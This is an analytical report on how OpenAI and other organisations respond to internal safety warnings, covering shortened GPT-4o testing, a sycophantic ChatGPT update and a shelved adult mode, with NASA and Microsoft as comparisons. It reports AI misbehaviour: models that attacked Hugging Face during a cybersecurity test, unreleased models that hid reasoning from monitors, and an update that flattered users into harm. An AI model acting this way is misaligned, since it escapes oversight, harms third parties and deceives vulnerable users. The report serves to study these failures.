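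Departures of safety leaders are best judged alongside other departures from the same company. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost its heads of ethics and safety systems, but also its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) cites one anonymous source who said the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. That is only one person's opinion, but safety alone cannot explain a group of departures that included the chief revenue officer.

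OpenAI also showed some restraint during the same months. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks and announced new security rules (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Pausing training sets back a company that is racing its rivals. But OpenAI was responding to an accident, and a company can react well to accidents while neglecting the work that would prevent them. David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and resigned in the autumn, made this criticism, arguing that learning by trial and error guarantees periodic failures (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

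### Separate or integrated teams

Chen argues for integration so that safety staff can influence a model while researchers are still designing it. In the July memo that Zeff saw, he wrote that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them on much shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. If a separate team finds a fault in a finished model two weeks before launch, it can do little more than ask for a delay, whereas a researcher working alongside the designers could have had the fault fixed months earlier. Several safety experts told The Information in 2024 that keeping Superalignment separate might have been a mistake, partly because it encouraged an "us-versus-them dynamic".

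Critics say a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product, The Next Web reports. Embedded staff are also the easiest people to borrow when a launch runs into trouble, and Repenning's simulation shows how repeated borrowing can permanently crowd out early work. Close contact with designers helps only if safety staff can keep some of their time for problems without deadlines.

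OpenAI's history does not settle the argument. Superalignment was a separate team but reportedly still ran short of compute, so being separate did little to help it without a protected budget. By either account, Preparedness was still intact when the models attacked Hugging Face. The merger of safety and research is too recent to judge, and its effects would be hard to distinguish from those of stronger models and faster releases.

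Outside AI, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which studied the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts, found weaknesses in both arrangements. Engineers close to the work suspected damage to the shuttle's wing and asked for photographs of it in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but raised no independent challenge. The shuttle programme funded their organisation, which the board believed let cost and schedule pressure influence safety decisions. The board recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and a safety organisation with its own funding.

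*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and make safer loans, so the reporting line may not have caused all of the difference.

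These findings favour a mixed arrangement, in which safety staff work alongside designers but have their own budget and a manager who is not responsible for the launch. OpenAI has part of this. A board committee oversees launch decisions, but the head of safety reports to a research executive. Formal independence is also useful only if staff feel free to use it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, reportedly over the handling of sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and warned the company's oversight bodies that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

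## Launch dates, testing time and advisers' objections

Safety staff who feel free to speak still need time to find faults and access to someone who can postpone the launch. At OpenAI they have sometimes lacked one or the other. In May 2024 the company launched GPT-4o on a date that safety staff had asked to move, and in April 2025 it released an update that some of its testers thought was slightly off. In March 2026 it shelved an erotic mode for ChatGPT that its advisers had unanimously opposed two months earlier, but their advice was one of several likely reasons.

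### How a fixed date shortens testing

Safety testing comes near the end of a model's development, so when the launch date is fixed, any earlier delay shortens the time left for testing. Suppose a company announces a launch 12 weeks ahead and plans eight weeks for training, three for safety tests and one for leaders to review the results. If training overruns by two weeks, or 25 percent, testing shrinks by two-thirds, from three weeks to one.

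If testers have a 10 percent chance of finding a particular fault on any one day, they have a 79 percent chance of finding it in 15 days but only a 41 percent chance in 5. A shorter review also leaves them less time to act on what they find. A fault that is found on the fourth day and takes a week to repair uses up most of the review period, leaving no time to test the repaired model before launch. A team in a hurry is also likely to keep its quick automated tests and drop the slower, possibly more important ones, in which specialists spend days trying to get dangerous answers out of the model.

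Companies can reduce the problem by testing unfinished versions while training continues. This works if the finished model behaves like the tested version, but late changes to training can make it behave differently.

A tester who wants more time usually has to ask a team leader, who then asks the executive in charge of research. That executive may not be free to move a date that the chief executive chose. The request is also hard to argue for, because the tester often has no finding yet and needs the extra days to find out whether there is a danger. The executive has to weigh a definite delay against a danger that nobody has shown to exist.

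### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that let people talk to ChatGPT and show it images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. Anonymous sources cited in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) said that OpenAI chose the date to take attention away from Google. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its rules on catastrophic risk.

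Reports differ slightly on how long the testing took. One source told Kahn and his co-authors that teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked at least 20 hours a day to finish. A Washington Post article, republished by the Sun Journal, says the tests took one week, and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that figure. Both figures can be right, because the Post was describing the tests for catastrophic risks, whereas the nine days seem to cover safety assessments in general and may include time for preparation or writing up results. Most likely, safety staff had about nine days with the model and spent about seven of them on the catastrophic-risk tests.

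Neither figure includes earlier work, so although the late stage was very short, OpenAI did not do all its safety testing in nine days. The preparedness team began practice runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o's risks, and that it used what they learned to build tests around weaknesses in earlier versions.

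Safety teams asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them against the wishes of commercial teams, but this time she told them the date could not change. Staff had other reasons to think the decision was already final. OpenAI had invited them to a launch party before the tests began, and the preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

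OpenAI's leaders had agreed in April that if the tests revealed anything alarming, the company would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was sensible because it could protect the public without delaying the launch, but it could only help with problems that testers found before 13 May.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on time. A source in Kahn and colleagues' article said the tests were not entirely complete or verified by then, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. The same source said a researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's views or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", but the researcher thought it might be "high". OpenAI's policy was to release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were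 in place.

OpenAI disputed most of this. It told Kahn and his co-authors that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine its release dates, and that the higher persuasion ratings came from a flaw in the later tests. It also said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The preparedness representative said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do it.

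OpenAI may be right that the tests were flawed, but outsiders could not check the ratings at the time because the company published its summary of the safety work, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), almost three months after the launch. A few more weeks of testing might have settled the disagreement over how to measure persuasion before the launch. However, the Post's sources said that staff had expected the model to pass. If leaders expected this too, they may have thought that extra testing would probably find nothing and that a delay would certainly lose them the publicity.

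### Testing time after GPT-4o

Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. There is little sign in later reports that it did. Kahn and his co-authors reported that many of Murati's teams thought o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024, was not ready either. Their source said Altman insisted on a quick launch largely to impress investors during a funding round. OpenAI replied with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of its board's safety committee, who said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations.

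In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine its most powerful models. GPT-4 had received six months of testing, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A current tester called the change reckless. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also reports a cut from months to days. OpenAI said it still prioritised safety, using automated tests and testing models that were nearly final.

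That answer could account for part of the fall. Software can run tests in an afternoon that once took people weeks, and GPT-4 is only one model, so it is a weak baseline. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Some OpenAI researchers also told the Financial Times that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons, and a faster method would not explain that loss of rigour.

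### The update that flattered users

No published account mentions an outside deadline for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Testers raised their concern before the release, and OpenAI considered it but went ahead. A week later, the company gave an unusually frank account of this decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

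Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving a new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. According to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The rate at which users returned had by then become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team.

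OpenAI also asked experienced staff to spend time with each new model, a step it called a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off. Accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss HH's sycophancy. The team may have discussed sycophancy there without naming it in its formal feedback. If so, the executives who approved the launch may have received a much vaguer warning than the one circulating among staff.

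OpenAI then had to decide whether some experts' subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good test scores and favourable user data. It launched the update, HH, and in its review described that decision as "the wrong call".

The user data was weaker evidence than it looked. As part of the update, OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and A/B tests use those same ratings, along with usage figures, to judge whether a version is better. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore do well in the A/B test because of the flattery. Only a measure that did not depend on users' approval could have caught the problem, and the vibe check was the closest OpenAI had. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although its own published guidelines discouraged sycophancy and its rival Anthropic had developed such a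 test in 2022.

Like laboratory tests, small trials tend to miss rare harm. After August 2025 OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users, equivalent to 560,000 people. In an A/B test on 10,000 users, that rate would mean about seven people, and some of them might have given flattering answers a thumbs-up. Heavy use was also ambiguous evidence of a good product. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used it more.

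OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version, from March. Altman acknowledged on X that the March version was also too flattering. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in science, mathematics and coding. ChatGPT did not get a clearly less flattering default model until GPT-5 in August.

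Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases. ChatGPT may not have caused every crisis. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT could reinforce delusions. The courts have not ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections.

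The review led to several changes in how OpenAI approves updates:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. Previously, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.
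- OpenAI announces small updates too and describes their known limitations.

These rules would probably have stopped HH if OpenAI had followed them. OpenAI has not published a list of launches the rules have blocked, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference they have made. Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that its new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

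### ChatGPT's adult mode

Altman announced on X in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, and OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. The company had taken the opposite position in 2021, when it banned developers from using its models for adult content. The year before, its staff had argued over Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, whose users were becoming emotionally dependent on their chatbots. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

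Hours before Altman's post, OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside advisers in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). They specialised in subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and the effects of technology on young people. OpenAI asked them to advise and pose questions but stated that it remained responsible for its decisions, so the council had no veto. The council also had little chance to influence the announcement. Altman had already promised erotica when OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it would ask the council how the feature might affect users' well-being. His post also surprised many of OpenAI's staff and executives.

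When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, every member objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The council may never have voted formally. The Decoder describes a vote in its opening lines but pushback further down, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* mentions only a unanimous warning.

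OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead despite their concerns, and it kept working on the feature. The meeting could still have changed the safeguards but was unlikely to change the decision.

The worry about minors was supported by the error rate of OpenAI's age-estimation software, which the Journal reported had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would treat 12 million minors as adults, though only some would seek erotic chats. An error rate of 1 percent would still misclassify a million. A stricter system would also wrongly restrict more adults, and some were already complaining about being treated as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry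 standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

### Why OpenAI shelved it

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode, saying that it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality. It added that getting the experience right would take more time. In mid-March the Journal still expected a launch in about a month, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

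The reports give several reasons why OpenAI shelved the feature. The advisers' opposition was probably not enough on its own, because OpenAI continued for two months after January and did not mention them in its early March statement. But when it shelved the feature, OpenAI said it first wanted research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The council had warned about very similar effects.

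The age-check error could explain a delay but does not fully explain an indefinite halt. A company waiting only for better software would not need to study attachment among adults.

OpenAI may have dropped adult mode to focus on other products. The timing fits this explanation well, since OpenAI closed Sora in the same week and was dropping other "side quests". Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, treats this change of focus as the main reason. Adult mode would have been easier to drop than a product that already had users and income.

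Heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that, according to Financial Times sources, criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive in OpenAI's decision to drop the feature. Investors had a recent example to worry about in xAI's chatbot Grok, whose users had flooded X with sexual images of real people, some of them minors. This led to bans in some regions and threats of legal action.

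The council may have had more influence through the press than in its meeting with OpenAI. The Journal made the council's opposition public in mid-March, and OpenAI shelved the feature within about two weeks. Investors who read the report would have learned that the company's own experts expected serious harm. But no source has said this changed the investors' minds, and several other things happened in the same two weeks.

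OpenAI has not cancelled adult mode. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, also opposed adult mode. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal article that The Currency carried. The company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work, Landymore reported for Futurism.

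OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed adult mode, but no published evidence establishes that it fired her for opposing it, as readers of some headlines might assume. OpenAI has not released any findings against her, and nobody has produced a message or a witness linking the dismissal to her objection. Her case therefore can't show that OpenAI punishes dissent. It could still have made colleagues more cautious, since they saw a critic of the project leave and could not check the reason either.

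### Vetoes, publicity and measurement

| | GPT-4o | Flattering update | Adult mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Safety teams | Model Behavior team | Eight outside advisers and some staff |
| Could they stop the launch? | No, but a "high" risk rating would have | No | No |
| When the public learned of the objection | Two months after the launch | A week after the launch | Before any launch, two months after the council objected |
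| Evidence behind the objection | A request for time, with no finding yet | Experts' impressions | A measured error rate in age checks; little data on emotional dependence |
| Outcome | Launched on schedule | Launched, then withdrawn within days | Shelved indefinitely |

None of the objectors had a veto, so the lack of one cannot explain why only adult mode stopped. A veto might well have delayed HH, because Model Behavior already had doubts and waiting would have done little harm. It is less clear that a veto would have helped with GPT-4o, because the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. The team might have asked for another two weeks but probably would not have blocked the model.

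Publicity fits the outcomes better. Adult mode was the only project whose critics became known while OpenAI could still easily change its plans. It was also the least valuable of the three projects to the company, so this comparison cannot show that publicity made the difference. Not every adviser can speak publicly, and a council that leaked each disagreement would soon stop receiving confidential briefings. OpenAI could avoid this problem by agreeing to publish the council's advice alongside its own decision when it launches a product.

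Measurements influenced OpenAI's decisions less than one might expect. The company knew about the 12 percent error in its age checks and went on preparing the launch, while its figures on HH were misleading. Measurements have the most influence when a company has decided beforehand how it will act on them. OpenAI had done this for GPT-4o's risk ratings, but it had published no maximum error rate for its age checks. Actual harm can also change a company's decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause some training.

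All of these cases became public through leaks or because something went wrong, so they probably make objections look less effective than they are. People have little reason to tell a journalist when an executive quietly gives a safety team two more weeks. Murati reportedly granted extra time more than once before GPT-4o, but the public does not know which launches she delayed or what the testers found as a result.

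## Conditions under which early warnings are acted on

When executives weigh a certain delay against an uncertain danger, a precaution that costs C and would avert a loss of L is worth taking if the chance of that loss exceeds C/L. For example, a delay that costs $20 million and would avert a $1 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 2 percent. Organisations usually wait for much stronger evidence than that, and often act only after the harm has occurred.

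### Why a 2 percent chance rarely persuades anyone

The rule compares the cost C with the average loss without the precaution, which is the chance of the loss multiplied by L. It assumes the precaution would definitely work. If two more weeks of testing have only an even chance of catching the fault, the average saving halves and the threshold rises to 4 percent.

Even a company that accepts the rule will find it hard to follow for long, because most of the warnings it acts on will be wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 launches would each cause a $1 billion loss. Safety staff warn about 8 of those 10 and, mistakenly, about 198 of the 990 harmless ones. If the company delays all 206 launches at $20 million each, and each delay fixes any fault, it spends $4.12 billion to avoid $8 billion in losses. The policy is worthwhile, but only 3.9 percent of the warnings are right. Even the useful delays would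 look pointless to leaders, because nothing would go wrong afterwards.

Ignoring warnings, by contrast, usually seems to work. A manager who dismisses ten of these warnings in a row has a two-in-three chance that nothing goes wrong. If nothing does, the manager has a record of launching on time, and the safety staff have a reputation for raising false alarms.

The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. If the company would lose only $100 million of the $1 billion, its own threshold is the $20 million cost of delay divided by $100 million, or 20 percent. A 3.9 percent chance of the loss then justifies a delay for society but not for shareholders, so an executive may understand the warning and still refuse the delay.

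Some waiting is sensible. Suppose a one-week check costs $2 million and would settle whether the warning is right. The company then pays $2 million for every warning and $20 million only in the 3.9 percent of cases where the fault is real, an average of $2.8 million. That is much cheaper than delaying every launch, but this approach only works if the check is reliable and the harm cannot happen during that week.

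### Research on ignored warnings

*Predictable Surprises* (Bazerman and Watkins, 2004) studies disasters that leaders had enough information to foresee. It divides a good response into recognising the threat, giving it priority over other business, and mobilising people and money against it. One of its main examples is airport security before 11 September 2001, where the main problem came after recognition. Government auditors had reported for years that passenger screening was weak, but the airlines, which paid for the screening, resisted more expensive measures.

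Each of these failures needs a different remedy. A company that misses a fault needs better tests, but one that hears of a possible fault and launches anyway, as OpenAI did with the update that flattered users, needs someone willing and able to delay the launch. More research into a danger would do little to help a company that accepts the danger is real but won't release the staff to deal with it.

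*Warnings* (Clarke and Eddy, 2017) focuses more on the people involved, examining the person giving the warning, the audience and the critics as well as the warning itself. In its account, the people who turn out to be right tend to be recognised experts who argue from data and feel personally responsible for being heard, though they can also be irritating. Audiences fail to act when nobody is clearly responsible for the problem or when they lack the training to follow the argument. Critics may have built their careers on the existing view, or may agree about the danger but insist that now is not the time to address it. One of the book's cases is Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who told US regulators from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were impossible, but the fraud continued until 2008.

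A warning can match this description and still be wrong, since many anxious experts with data are mistaken. The scheme is more useful for choosing which warnings to investigate than for deciding which are true. It also suggests a specific difficulty for AI safety staff, because Clarke and Eddy find that audiences discount any disaster that has never happened before, and none of the worst outcomes that AI researchers describe has happened before.

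In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) treat a warning of armed conflict as an attempt at persuasion. It can fail because of the evidence, the political situation or the relationship between the person warning and the official who receives it, as well as because leaders lack the will to act. Studies like these tend to blame the audience, but Meyer and his colleagues also expect the person giving the warning to do some of the work. A safety researcher who tells an executive that a model "feels off" has given the executive very little to act on. The researcher has a better chance of persuading the executive by adding which behaviour is worrying, how likely it is and what a week's delay would establish.

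### False alarms and hindsight

Leaders often justify inaction by pointing to past panics. For the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They judged only four to be false alarms: the US swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976 and official action over saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Most of the others were real risks, open questions, trade-offs between two risks, or alarms that had never led to regulation.

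Hansen and Tickner started from a list of complaints about overreaction, and they did not count an alarm as a regulatory mistake if no regulator had acted on it. Their result of four in 88 shows that expensive overreactions are rarer than critics claim, but it doesn't measure how often warnings in general are wrong. A company or regulator that is almost never wrong when it acts is probably acting too late, since the imaginary company above does best when 96 percent of its delays are unnecessary.

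A more serious objection is that researchers usually choose cases by starting with a disaster and looking back for someone who predicted it, and they will nearly always find one. If the imaginary company had ignored all 206 warnings, a historian of its eight predicted disasters would conclude that the safety staff were right every time, because the historian would never look at the other 198 warnings. Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement in a single case. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them an ending. Those people rated the ending they had heard as having been more likely all along, even though Fischhoff had made up most of the endings.

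Clarke and Eddy partly avoid the problem by devoting half their book to warnings whose outcomes were still unknown in 2017, including ones about pandemics and AI. The pandemic came three years later. One success is not much of a test, but choosing cases before the outcome is known is the right method. For cases that are already over, the best protection is to look only at what people wrote at the time and ask what a reasonable manager would have done with it.

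### NASA before the Columbia accident

Warnings about NASA's shuttle workforce were public years before the loss of Columbia in February 2003. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in *Space Shuttle* (2000) that NASA had cut its shuttle workforce from about 3,000 to about 1,800 since 1995, and that staff showed signs of overwork. An independent team that NASA had commissioned reached similar conclusions. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just chaired NASA's safety advisory panel, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. He feared that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin, though he said the next flight was not his concern.

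NASA responded to these warnings by stopping its staff cuts in December 1999 and hiring again. But strong outside pressure favoured its high-profile project, the International Space Station. The station was over budget, and the White House and Congress were treating the deadline for finishing its core, 19 February 2004, as a test of whether NASA could manage the project at all. One manager sent colleagues a screensaver that counted down to the date.

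In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank during launch and hit one of its booster rockets. Managers let flights continue while engineers studied the problem. Two launches later, foam hit Columbia's wing and caused the accident that killed its crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA's deadline for space station construction may have begun to influence managers' decisions, including how they handled the October strike.

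The workforce warnings did not predict the foam strike, and a larger staff might have made the same decision about Atlantis, which limits what the case can show. It does show fairly clearly that NASA acted on the less disruptive part of the advice. Hiring cost money but did not affect the schedule. Grounding the fleet in October 2002 would have put the station date at risk, and NASA stopped flying only after the accident, for about two and a half years.

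### Microsoft's move to security

Microsoft moved far more people after a warning than NASA did, but it too had already suffered harm. In 2023, hackers linked to China stole email from senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, concluded that the hack should never have succeeded and that the company's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider pausing new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

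The board could not enforce this, but its members spoke for a government that was also one of Microsoft's largest customers, and Russian hackers had broken into the company's own email only months before. In May 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft also linked part of its senior executives' pay to security. By September it said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on security. That was roughly 15 percent of the company's workforce of about 228,000.

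Microsoft did not say how many of the 34,000 were already doing security work, and "equivalent" means that the figure is a sum of parts of many people's time. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the size of the shift, though it was undoubtedly large. Microsoft had started its security programme in November 2023, before the board reported, so the report probably enlarged an effort that began in response to the hack.

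An earlier warning from inside Microsoft had much less effect. In ProPublica's *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security* (Dudley, 2024), former employee Andrew Harris says he spent years urging the company to fix a weakness in its login software. He says managers resisted partly because admitting the flaw could have lost Microsoft a large government contract. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds attacks, which became public in 2020. Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was its highest priority and that it reviews every reported security issue carefully. If Harris's account is right, he had better evidence than most people who give warnings, because he could describe exactly how an attack would work.

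Results since then have been mixed. In April 2025 Microsoft said that five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on 11 more. Three months later, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A patch Microsoft had issued earlier that month did not fully fix the flaw. The engineers may still have prevented other attacks, but nobody can count those. Outside pressure has also weakened. In January 2025 the US government dismissed the review board's members, so the board never checked whether Microsoft had followed its advice.

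### Resignations and employee warnings in 2026

AI company staff gave public warnings of several kinds and levels of detail in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter in which he described a world "in peril" and wrote that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles guided its actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps. Neither letter, as Scripps quotes it, named a safety project that had lost staff or compute, and neither resignation is known to have changed how either company allocates them.

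Over the summer, staff began to act together. By 28 July, 1,134 AI company employees had signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to the copy of its list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Roughly one in ten Anthropic employees had signed, based on its headcount of about 5,300 two months later. About a quarter of all signatories withheld their names. Those named included a senior leader, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who helps decide what the company's researchers work on.

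Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in posts that reached 100 million people. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on the safety staff, so he was criticising work he had done himself. He thought Anthropic understood the risks but felt compelled to race in case someone less careful won, whereas many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake (The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reproduces much of the text). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

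David Robinson, who criticised OpenAI's trial-and-error approach, had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned in October. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Financial Express' *'Not nearly careful enough'*. OpenAI had recently done both.

The broadest warning came in late November, when Axios reported the concerns of more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the companies' unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Daily Sabah reported that some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training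 to stop. Several worried that executives did not understand how severe the risks were and would put profit first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. Neither company directly addressed the charge about profits. That charge rests on anonymous sources and would be hard to prove or refute without knowing what executives had turned down.

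### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI immediately stopped some research work after its models attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the incident and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might cross the capability threshold for the most serious hacking ability. Mia Glaese, who leads research and safety, put more weight on the incident, telling reporters that everything OpenAI was doing was meant to prevent a repeat (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*).

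OpenAI's response moved resources as well as stopping work. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the research it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with its stronger models. The company estimates that the monitors need about 20 percent as much compute as the work they cover. This allocation grows automatically with that work, unlike the fixed amount of compute that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research into its new secure environments first, while other work on Astra waited.

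*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) likewise describes a shift of resources towards safety, though its full size is not public. Forlini reported expert estimates that the compute for investigating the July incident cost $4 million to $15 million. That would pay for only two to eight days of safety research at Anthropic's estimated rate of spending. The engineering work and lost training time probably cost OpenAI much more. OpenAI described the cost as "great" but gave no figure.

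OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products already had at the time of the incident, and concluded that they would have prevented it (*Path to Astra*, 2026). So the company had suitable protection but had not applied it to this research. Doing so would have used compute and slowed experiments. OpenAI has not said whether anyone asked for this before July, or who refused any such request, which would reveal a lot about how it handles early warnings.

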